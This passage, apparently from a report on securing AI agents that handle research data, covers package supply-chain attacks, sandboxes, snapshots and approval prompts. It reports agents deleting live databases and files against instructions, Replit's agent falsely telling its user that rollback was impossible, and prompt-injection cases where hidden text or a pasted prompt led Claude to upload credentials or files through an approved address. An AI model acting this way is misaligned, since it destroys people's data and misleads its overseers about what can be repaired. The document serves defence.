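Later attackers used startup hooks. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found them in LiteLLM's October release. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) describes the same method in two 17 November releases of Microsoft's package for building agents. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, that hijacking lasted 45 minutes, and five days later Microsoft had still not explained how it happened.

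### Comparing the defences

The main defences act at different steps of the installation, and each prevents some legitimate work.

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image, with no further installation | New packages entering during the run | Hostile code already in the image | Any method that needs missing software |
| Prebuilt packages only | Hostile build scripts | Code that runs on import or through a startup hook | Use of software available only as source code |
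| Waiting period for new releases | Malicious releases that someone detects in time | Older malicious packages and undetected malware | Use of new features and urgent security fixes |
| Internal mirror with checked packages | Packages outside the institution's selection | Malware that the checks miss | Use of packages that nobody has approved yet |
| No network after set-up | Direct uploads by a package during the analysis | Damage to files and results | Later installations and queries to online databases |

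Allowing only prebuilt packages, as Claude Science does for Python, gives limited protection. The malicious Lightning release was itself a prebuilt file, and the rule would not stop the startup hooks of October and November either. It also excludes a lot of research code, because small projects often publish only their source.

A waiting period would have worked well in all of these cases. Installers can ignore releases less than, say, seven days old, and PyPI removed the March, April and November releases within hours. Some malware would still be discovered if everybody waited, because detection doesn't depend entirely on victims. Socket flagged the Lightning releases within minutes by examining new uploads. A more serious concern is that a delay also holds back security fixes, so someone must be able to make exceptions. A waiting period doesn't help against an invented package name that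 an attacker registered months ago.

Cutting off the network after set-up is the only one of these measures that protects the patient data once a malicious package is installed. It works only if the harness installs the software first, then cuts the connection, and then mounts the count table. If the data or any passwords are present during installation, a hostile build script can send them out before the connection is cut. The network must also stay off while the package and the data are in the same sandbox.

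With the network off, an agent that finds it needs another package an hour into the analysis can't install it. The harness could let the agent request the package from a separate sandbox that has network access but no patient data. That sandbox would build a new image, and the harness would restart the analysis from it, still with the network off. The agent would lose any unsaved variables in its notebook session, and the request would take minutes instead of seconds. These drawbacks seem acceptable for confidential data. A researcher who works only with public data may prefer a waiting period and an open connection to the registry.

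### Mirrors as part of the boundary

With a mirror, administrators can approve packages in one place, block a bad release for every sandbox at once and see which projects installed it. The mirror can also keep old versions that a study needs after their authors withdraw them.

The protection a mirror offers depends largely on someone checking the packages. A mirror that automatically copies whatever a sandbox requests will pass on a package with an invented name or a malicious new release, just as the public registry would. It may even prolong an attack, because if it copied LiteLLM during the two and a half hours before the quarantine, it could keep supplying that copy until an administrator deleted it. A mirror limited to a short approved list is safer, but administrators have to review every requested package and all its dependencies. A small research group may not have anyone to do that.

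Another risk is that an installer using both an institution's own packages and public ones could fetch a public package in place of an internal one with the same name. Churilov recalls that the researcher Alex Birsan showed this in a 2021 disclosure. The mirror should therefore reserve internal names and never look for them in a public registry.

Code in the sandbox can also contact the mirror, so the mirror is part of the sandbox's boundary. A mirror usually needs internet access to fetch new packages. If the agent's code can exploit a flaw in the mirror and run commands there, it gains that access, even if the sandbox blocks all direct connections. A mirror failed in one of the OpenAI incidents disclosed in summer 2026. If the mirror holds passwords for other internal services, the code could use those too.

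Even without such a flaw, a mirror that forwards unknown package names to a public registry sends out text that the agent's code has chosen. Stealing data this way is hard because an attacker can't normally read the registry's logs. A mirror that fetches packages from any web address is much more dangerous, since the attacker could supply an address on their own server that contains patient data.

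Uploads need the same attention. If sandboxes can write to the mirror, one infected analysis can replace a package that all the others install. An agent that can upload to a public registry can also affect strangers. Claude published a package in another incident disclosed that summer.

The safest arrangement is a package mirror that is read-only for the sandboxes and runs on a machine without access to hospital systems. A separate service can fetch and check new packages and copy them to the mirror, so the mirror needs no internet connection. This adds a second service to maintain, but a flaw in the mirror no longer gives the agent's code a direct route to the internet.

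## Deleted data and the means of undoing an agent's changes, 2025 to 2026

Checking packages protects data from hostile code, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the data with an ordinary command. That risk became widely known in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit, an online service for building and running software, deleted a customer's live database.

### Deletions with valid permission

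The customer, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an application by telling Replit's agent what he wanted, and the agent could run commands on the live database. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged running unauthorised commands and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment".

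The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to the blogger Jack Vanlightly, he tried one anyway and got his data back. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that restores a project and its database to an earlier checkpoint. An agent may therefore be wrong about what it can undo, so users should test the restore procedure themselves before they need it.

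Replit's chief executive apologised after the company's AI agent deleted another company's live database. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollbacks among Replit's fixes. If the agent works on a development database and has no access to the live one, its mistakes don't affect customers' records.

On 24 April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the company's system. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent used a token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held both the live database and its backups. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

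Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if a customer deleted them through its website, but not if a program deleted them. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee had told another customer that such a loss was immediate and permanent. But Railway recovered PocketOS's data. According to Tom's Hardware, it now keeps every deleted volume for 48 hours, regardless of how it was deleted.

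In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox kept older versions that the agent could not reach.

The users had not asked for any of these deletions, but the accounts and tokens that the agents used had permission to delete, so the commands went through. Running the agents in gVisor or a microVM would not have prevented the deletions, because the same commands would still have reached the database over a permitted connection or acted on the shared folder.

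Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the reports gave the outcome, 40% of cases ended in permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People rarely publish accidents that they fixed quickly, so these figures probably overstate how often the damage is permanent.

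### Limiting what a command can destroy

The simplest remedy is to mount the original data read-only and give the agent a separate folder for its own work. The economist paulgp describes such a set-up in *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, with a project's main database mounted read-only, one folder for outputs and another for scratch work. The hospital researcher in the earlier example could do the same with her sequencing files and count table. For data in a database server, she would give the agent a read-only login.

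Mounting only what the task needs also helps. In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross explains that the copy contained a directory junction, a Windows folder that links to another location, and that the agent misread where the copy ended. In a container with only the test copy mounted, the agent normally could not have reached the linked location.

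A read-only data mount does not protect the working folder. Anthropic warns in its guide to isolating Claude Code that an agent in a sandbox can still modify the project if the project folder is writable. After a week of analysis, the hospital's working folder might hold fitted models and aligned sequences that took days to compute.

A mount that forbids deletion can protect such results. Making the files read-only doesn't prevent deletion on Linux, because deleting a file counts as a change to its folder. An administrator can instead mark the folder as append-only, so that programs can add files but not remove or rename them. Landlock, a Linux mechanism for restricting programs, can also let a program create and write files but not delete them.

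An agent that can't delete a file can still destroy it by overwriting it, which was more common than deletion in Zhong and colleagues' reports. The storage therefore has to keep the old version of each file when a new one arrives, as Dropbox did for Baude, and the agent must not have permission to purge old versions. These rules can break ordinary software, because many programs save a file by writing a temporary one and renaming it over the original, which an append-only folder doesn't allow. It makes sense to apply the rules to finished results and exempt a scratch folder.

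Delayed deletion protects only the kinds of object it covers, which for Railway's 48-hour delay means storage volumes. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command removed part of a database with all its tables. The delay didn't apply because the volume still existed. A reply said that Railway could do nothing without backups.

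### Snapshots and their cost

A copy-on-write snapshot preserves an entire folder or disk without copying it at the start. The file system divides the disk into small, fixed-size blocks and records which ones hold the current data. When the agent changes a block, the system keeps the old one and writes the new contents elsewhere. To restore the snapshot, the system switches back to the old blocks.

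The table compares a full copy with a snapshot when an agent changes 3 GB of a 200 GB data set, assuming the disk copies 500 MB per second. The snapshot times are for two common Linux systems, Btrfs and LVM, and come from a comparison of methods in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026).

| | Full copy | Block-level snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra storage before the agent starts | 200 GB | Almost none |
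| Extra storage after the changes | 200 GB | About 3 GB |
| Time to create | 400 seconds | 10–100 milliseconds |
| Time to restore | 400 seconds | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Extra storage to keep the state before each of ten such changes | 2,000 GB | About 30 GB |
| If the disk fails | Survives if it is on another disk | Lost with the original |

The researcher could avoid the 400-second restoration by using the full copy in place of the damaged data, but she would then have no spare copy. If she knew exactly which files had changed, she could copy back only those, which might take as little as six seconds.

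The snapshot's advantage depends on copying blocks instead of whole files. OverlayFS, the Linux file system behind most container layers, copies a file in full the first time a program changes it. If the data set has 100 files of 2 GB each and the agent changes 30 MB in every file, a block-level snapshot keeps about 3 GB of old data, while OverlayFS copies all 200 GB. Some programs rewrite an entire file to save a small edit, and then even a block-level snapshot must keep the entire old file.

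A snapshot on the same disk shares most of its blocks with the original, so a disk failure destroys both. An agent with permission to delete the whole volume may also destroy both, as happened at PocketOS. Even with snapshots, valuable data needs a full backup copy elsewhere, under credentials the agent does not have.

Restoring only the files can also leave the agent's environment inconsistent. If the agent has loaded the count table into a running R session and damaged it there, restoring the file doesn't repair the copy in memory, and the next save could write the damaged table back to disk. DeltaBox therefore saves files and running programs together. It freezes the current layer of changed files and adds an empty layer on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the process, from which it can quickly start another. Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changed about 12% of the memory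 and only 0.005% of the files, so storing just the differences saves a lot of work.

In the DeltaBox paper's tests on software-repair tasks, saving a state took 10.83 milliseconds, during which the agent was waiting for the model anyway. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had to rebuild the process from disk. E2B, an existing sandbox system, took over a second to save and 425 milliseconds to restore. The difference matters for agents that try many alternatives and return to an earlier state after each, but a researcher who restores a data set once a month would hardly notice it.

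A more common problem is that other people keep working after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the whole snapshot also erased whatever a colleague had written since. Restoring only if nobody had changed the file since avoided that loss but sometimes left the mistake in place. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Most scientific data formats have no such merge, so the safest course is to give the agent a folder nobody else uses.

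Git, the version-control program that many researchers use for code, records only the files that the user has added, and researchers often exclude large data files and anything confidential. Zhong and colleagues also point out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with the rest of the project. Keeping a copy of the history on another server avoids this problem if the agent can't erase that copy too.

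### Database branches

A database branch is a writable copy of a database that initially shares its stored blocks with the original. The system stores new blocks only for data that changes in either copy, so a branch of a 200 GB database with 3 GB of changes needs about 3 GB of extra space. The agent receives a login that works only on the branch, where it can rewrite or drop any table. Deleting the branch discards all the agent's changes.

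Moving good changes back to the original takes more care. If the agent has corrected a unit of measurement or added a column, a person can read its script, test it on a new branch and run it on the original. Replacing the original with the branch would be quicker but would erase any patient records staff had added in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar danger in a small database. Removing a table the agent had created made the database look just as it had before, but also deleted a row that somebody else had since added to the table.

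A database branch protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original by mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after confusing it with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Having a test database didn't prevent the loss, because the agent could also delete the live one. The sandbox should therefore contain only the branch's login. A branch of a patient database also contains real patient data, so it needs the same protection against disclosure as the original.

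### Changes that take effect only after a check

Databases have long offered transactions, in which a program makes a group of changes and then commits or cancels them all together. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed something similar for agents. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that produces it, so the system should act, show the result and let the user undo it. If an action cannot be undone, the system should limit the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

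The usefulness of such a system depends largely on how it decides what to commit. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that blocks commands on a list of destructive ones and runs harmless ones directly. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command returns an error. The prototype recovered from all 20 failures that Yan induced. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mostly because the prototype had to copy a 250 MB folder. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the increase between those two times is 39%. Copying a 200 GB data set before each command would be impractical.

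A more serious weakness is that a successful deletion doesn't return an error. If a script that isn't on the blocked list empties the count table and finishes normally, the prototype commits the change and discards the copy. It handles half-finished installations well, but it would not have detected the kind of damage that Lemkin and Baude suffered.

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds every change in a separate area until the user commits it. The agent sees the changed files, while the originals stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit.

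To test this, the team wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task, including one in which a script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original. The original files were still safe in all 11 projects because no user had committed the changes.

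YoloFS read and wrote at nearly the same speed as an ordinary Linux file system. In a long test that involved building the Linux kernel, the main delay it added was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. But YoloFS copies a whole file when a program opens it for writing, so the scattered changes in the 200 GB example would require copying far more data than the agent changed. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and their damage was easy to see in a list of files. Such a list would not show that an agent had swapped the patient groups in a table it was supposed to edit.

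*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that checks each command after it runs. The system takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command and withholds the output while an approver reviews a report of the command's effects. If the approver rejects them, the system discards the container and starts another from the snapshot. The network stays off throughout, because a rollback cannot undo anything sent out of the container. The report lists attempted connections and the files the program had read beforehand, so the approver can still see failed attempts to leak data.

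### Actions that cannot be rolled back

Restoring the sandbox from a snapshot doesn't undo changes to anything outside the snapshot. If the hospital's agent has emailed a result to a partner laboratory, the message stays in the recipient's inbox. Cancelling a cluster job doesn't return the computing time it has used, and a supplier may refuse to take back opened reagents. An instrument run may use up a patient's only tissue sample.

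A dry run checks an action without performing it. The job scheduler Slurm has an option that validates a job script and estimates when the job would start, without submitting it. Many laboratory robots have a simulator that can catch an impossible movement or an overfilled well. But dry runs can't catch everything. A simulation would not have shown the air bubble that spoiled one of Coscientist's experiments, and a job that passes Slurm's check can still analyse the wrong files.

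With delayed release, the agent prepares an action and other software holds it until the rest of the task has passed a check. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

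In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix held back all 500 that should not be sent and released all 500 valid ones. It was less successful at recovering from faults. When researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in a simulation of a shop's customer service, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Most alternatives finished two or fewer, although a simpler method that replays the work from a saved state finished 16. Atomix depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. If a developer mislabels an email tool as reversible, its messages are sent immediately.

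*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of where the contents of each action came from. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless alone, but the summary might reveal the password. Cordon keeps file changes in a temporary copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole chain of steps before releasing anything.

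Cordon stopped the forbidden action in all 45 risky workflows the team tested, while imitations of existing defences stopped it in 14. Its median rollback time was 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks. Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, but that excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval, which could easily be the largest delay.

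Delayed release suits actions at the end of a task, such as sending a report, but works badly when the agent needs the outcome to continue. For example, an agent can't use an experiment's results to choose the next one while the first is still waiting in an outbox. For instrument runs, the laboratory could have someone check a batch of experiments at once, then let the agent see all the results before it plans the next batch.

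Compensating actions, such as stopping a cluster job and deleting its output, repair some of the damage. Other people may already have acted on the mistake, so Atomix reports any compensation that fails instead of treating the task as undone. *Always-On Agents* adds that a system must record what information led to each action at the time it takes the action. Without that record, someone who finds a false entry in an agent's memory can't tell which orders or messages depended on it.

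Retrying can also cause harm. If a cluster accepts a job but its reply gets lost, the agent may submit the job again and pay for it twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, found severe duplication of this kind, although its main experiments used two small models. The usual remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so the receiving service ignores repeats.

Separate credentials are the most reliable of these measures because they work even when a mistake goes unrecognised. A token for submitting cluster jobs should not be able to delete storage, and code that analyses data doesn't need the password for ordering reagents. PocketOS would have kept its database if its token had allowed only changes to web domains. Railway has been improving how customers set such limits, according to daily.dev.

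### Whether undo encourages carelessness

One risk of letting people undo anything is that they will give agents more freedom and check their work less. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. In those of Zhong and colleagues' reports where this information was available, 10% of users discovered the harm only later and another 8% remained unaware of it. A snapshot that expires after 48 hours is little help to a researcher who doesn't open the damaged file for a month.

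But leaving out a way to recover data doesn't make an agent careful. Replit's agent deleted the database despite explicit instructions and then claimed nobody could restore it. It doesn't reliably make users careful either, since many approve an agent's requests without reading them. The YoloFS tests suggest that showing an agent the effects of its commands can help it correct mistakes it would otherwise miss. The tests don't show how people would behave, because Zhong and colleagues used a program to play the user.

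It is better to decide in advance how much freedom each safeguard justifies. A laboratory can let an agent freely change the agent's working folder if snapshots are kept for longer than mistakes usually take to be noticed, and if someone has successfully restored one. A person should still commit changes to shared data, because restoring an earlier snapshot could erase colleagues' newer work. Snapshots can't undo sent emails, orders, instrument actions or the disclosure of patient data, so they don't justify relaxing the limits on these.

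## From approval prompts to enforced limits, October 2025 to May 2026

Protection against irreversible harm has to work before the agent acts. On people's own computers, that protection at first depended on the user's approval. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, the company saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

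### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's usage records showed that users approved about 93% of requests. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A later coding study with 1,053 paid testers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives better evidence. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command shown in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

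The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a researcher with patient data would be. But the stakes were the same throughout the session, so they don't explain why the testers became less careful over time.

The information in a request also matters. In real use, people rejected 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a command may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 31 of their 290 reports of file damage, the user had approved an uninformative request. In another 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

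Many people also write standing rules to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, and many of these allowed any Python script. A similar rule for R would let an agent empty the hospital's count table without asking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

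### Claude Code's process sandbox

In October 2025, Anthropic added a process sandbox to Claude Code, built on Seatbelt for macOS and Bubblewrap for Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that commands inside the sandbox can change files only in the current working folder and can contact only approved servers. The operating system applies the same limits to every program a command starts. Claude Code can run commands without asking the user as long as they stay within these limits.

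To download DESeq2 from inside this sandbox, R has to go through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and makes connections on R's behalf. R can't bypass it, because the operating system blocks direct internet connections and leaves open only a local channel to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against its allowlist. If Bioconductor is on the list, the download goes ahead. If not, the user can refuse, allow the connection once or add the address permanently.

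The file and network limits depend on each other. If code can read the user's login keys and contact any server, it can leak the keys. If it can change any file, it may be able to alter a system program that has network access and so escape the network limits.

Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how carefully people answered the remaining prompts. Anthropic's staff mostly write software, so a laboratory that uses many online databases might see a smaller reduction.

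Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of agent actions. One group first wrote standing rules, which cut its average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than a group that judged every action. When prompted, participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. An enforced limit works even when nobody is paying attention.

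The limits in Claude Code had several gaps, which Anthropic lists in the sandbox's documentation:

- Commands could by default read almost the whole computer. The hospital researcher would have to block her home folder herself and then permit the project folder.
- The sandbox covered only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools and its connectors to outside services followed separate permission rules.
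- If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless an administrator had chosen to make this an error.
- After a command failed because of the sandbox, Claude could ask to run it again outside. An organisation could turn this option off.

Prompts to run commands outside the sandbox bring back approval fatigue. When a scientific program fails in the sandbox, the user has a good reason to approve running it outside, and the command then runs with all the user's permissions.

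Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received three reports of code that ran before Claude Code had asked the user anything. In one, an attacker could add a settings file to a code repository that started a program as soon as somebody opened the project. Researchers routinely open unfamiliar repositories, often to get the code behind a published paper. Claude Code now waits for the user to trust the folder before it reads such settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a repository's settings also can't turn off permission checks.

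### Codex's sandbox

OpenAI's Codex uses the same operating-system tools on macOS and Linux, and adds seccomp filters on Linux. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands can normally write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and have no network access. Codex also makes a project's Git history read-only so that a sandboxed command can't erase it, but this means commits have to run outside the sandbox.

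Network access in Codex, once turned on, is unrestricted unless the user also turns on a separate proxy with its own allowlist. A researcher who wants R to download one package could easily miss the proxy setting.

The cloud version installs software with the network on, then removes any stored passwords and normally turns the network off before the agent starts. This is close to the safest order for installing packages, except that the passwords are present during installation.

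On Windows, OpenAI had to build its own sandbox. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that needed no administrator rights. It changed the settings programs use to reach the network, so that most connections failed. This worked for ordinary tools such as Git, but a program could ignore the settings and connect directly. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and firewall rules block that account's connections. Setting up both requires an administrator, which is a reasonable requirement for a limit that hostile code can't simply ignore.

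Like Claude Code, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer by default. Users can block particular files, and researchers should block any confidential data that the task doesn't need.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, which it designed for office workers who may not understand shell commands. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The code can access only the folders that the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords stay in the host's protected store. For each folder, the user can permit reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion.

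At first, the loop that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only the code inside. It also moved local connectors to the host, partly because some had to work with databases there. The virtual machine therefore doesn't restrict local connectors.

The programmer Willison (2026) praised Anthropic for explaining its sandboxes, because most such products have too little documentation for people to judge them. The table compares Anthropic's three designs with Codex running on a user's own computer.

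| Product and boundary | Whom it mainly protects | What the user must judge | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat product: gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic and its other customers | Which files to upload and which services to connect | Uploaded files and connected services |
| Claude Code: process sandbox on the user's computer | The user | Commands and addresses outside the limits | The working folder, and most other files for reading |
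| Claude Cowork: virtual machine on the user's computer | The user, particularly one who can't judge commands | Which folders to select and which services to connect | Selected folders, connected services and local connectors |
| Codex: process sandbox on the user's computer | The user | Requests to go outside the limits | The workspace, and most other files for reading |

For the hospital researcher, Cowork best protects files unrelated to the study by default. Claude Code and Codex are more convenient because they can use software she has already installed, but she has to block access to the rest of her data. The chat product doesn't run the agent's code on her computer, but she can use it only if the hospital lets her upload the data.

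Anthropic says in its comparison that Cowork doesn't rely on the user's judgement. This is true of individual commands, but the user still decides what the agent can reach. Users can easily overlook Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools, which bypass the virtual machine's network limits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*.

### The red-team exercise

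In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether a trusted employee could be the source of an attack. The researcher emailed the employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the employee ran it. The prompt looked like ordinary set-up instructions but included a step to read the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode them and send them to an outside address. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

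Training the model against prompt injection helped little because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that the environment has to stop such an attack by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the upload.

Claude Code's default file limits might not have been enough, because they let commands read most of the computer. The default network limits would have blocked the upload unless the employee approved the new address. But someone who had just been persuaded to run the prompt might also have approved the address. An organisation can prevent this by blocking all unlisted addresses, with no option for employees to approve them. A hospital that handles patient data should choose this setting, even though researchers will have to wait for an administrator to add each new database.

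### The upload through an approved address

Even a strict allowlist failed in another case. Anthropic had approved api.anthropic.com because Claude's code needs to contact the company's servers. But the same address accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account, including an attacker's.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a security researcher's account from October 2025, showed how to exploit this in the hosted chat product. A malicious document contained instructions for Claude to save a user's earlier conversation as a file and upload it with the attacker's access key. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its security programme, then said five days later that this had been a mistake.

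The weakness was still there when Cowork was released in January. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days later, describes a user who gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file presented as a guide to analysing them. The file contains hidden instructions in tiny white text on a white background. Claude follows them and uploads the largest document it can find to the attacker's account, and Cowork never asks for approval. The demonstration used one of Anthropic's smaller models, but Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger one, uploaded customer records in a similar test.

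The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed. The proxy allowed the connection because the hostname was approved, but a hostname only identifies a server. The rest of the request determines whether the code queries the model or uploads a file, and the access key determines whose account receives the file. An allowlist entry therefore gives the code access to every function reachable at that address, under any account whose key it has. Anthropic now describes such an entry as a grant of capability.

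Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect requests to Anthropic's servers. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to the server as one from any other customer. Embrace The Red had suggested in October that the sandbox accept only the logged-in user's account.

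The repair covers only Anthropic's own address. GitHub poses the same problem, as it does in Claude Science. Each service needs its own rule to separate downloads from uploads. Claude Code's web version has such a rule for Git. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real password, checks that the agent is uploading only to the permitted branch, then adds the password to the request.

Rules like this require the proxy to read the request, but web traffic is normally encrypted. The standard proxy in Claude Code doesn't decrypt it, so sandboxed code may even be able to name an approved host and reach a different one through the same large web provider. An organisation can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, but this adds maintenance and another program that handles confidential data. For the hospital, it is simpler to allow only a read-only package mirror and databases that don't accept uploads.

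Anthropic says that the third-party isolation software it uses, such as gVisor, has been dependable, and that the allowlist proxy it built itself was the part that failed.

### Automatic review

An agent can do harm without crossing any boundary, for example by ruining results in a folder it is allowed to write to. Sometimes it has a good reason to leave the sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also use a second model to review the agent's actions.

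Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version of auto mode that the company introduced in March 2026. Read-only actions and file edits in the project folder go ahead without review. A model reviews most other actions, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

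In Anthropic's test, this review stopped 83% of overreaching actions and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The 83% comes from 52 real cases, about nine of which got through, so the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

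Automatic review still did far better than people in the August experiment, stopping 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had mostly approved. But those commands were clearly dangerous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested requests with unclear limits, such as a request to delete old experiment files that didn't say whose. The automatic reviewers in three coding agents approved most of the actions that went too far, from 54% in Claude Code (13 of 24) to 93% in Codex (78 of 84).

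In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that the action broke, so no reviewer could have known it. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, the reviewers missed only 8–26% of them. When the team reran the tasks with the rules included, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The hospital researcher could therefore get much better protection by adding to her request that the agent may delete only her own temporary files from this study.

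Prompt injection also gets through occasionally. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with OpenAI's equivalent reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. The attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards, so the comparison may be out of date. In a separate test designed to find weaknesses, Anthropic's reviewer still missed 7% of attacks after improvements.

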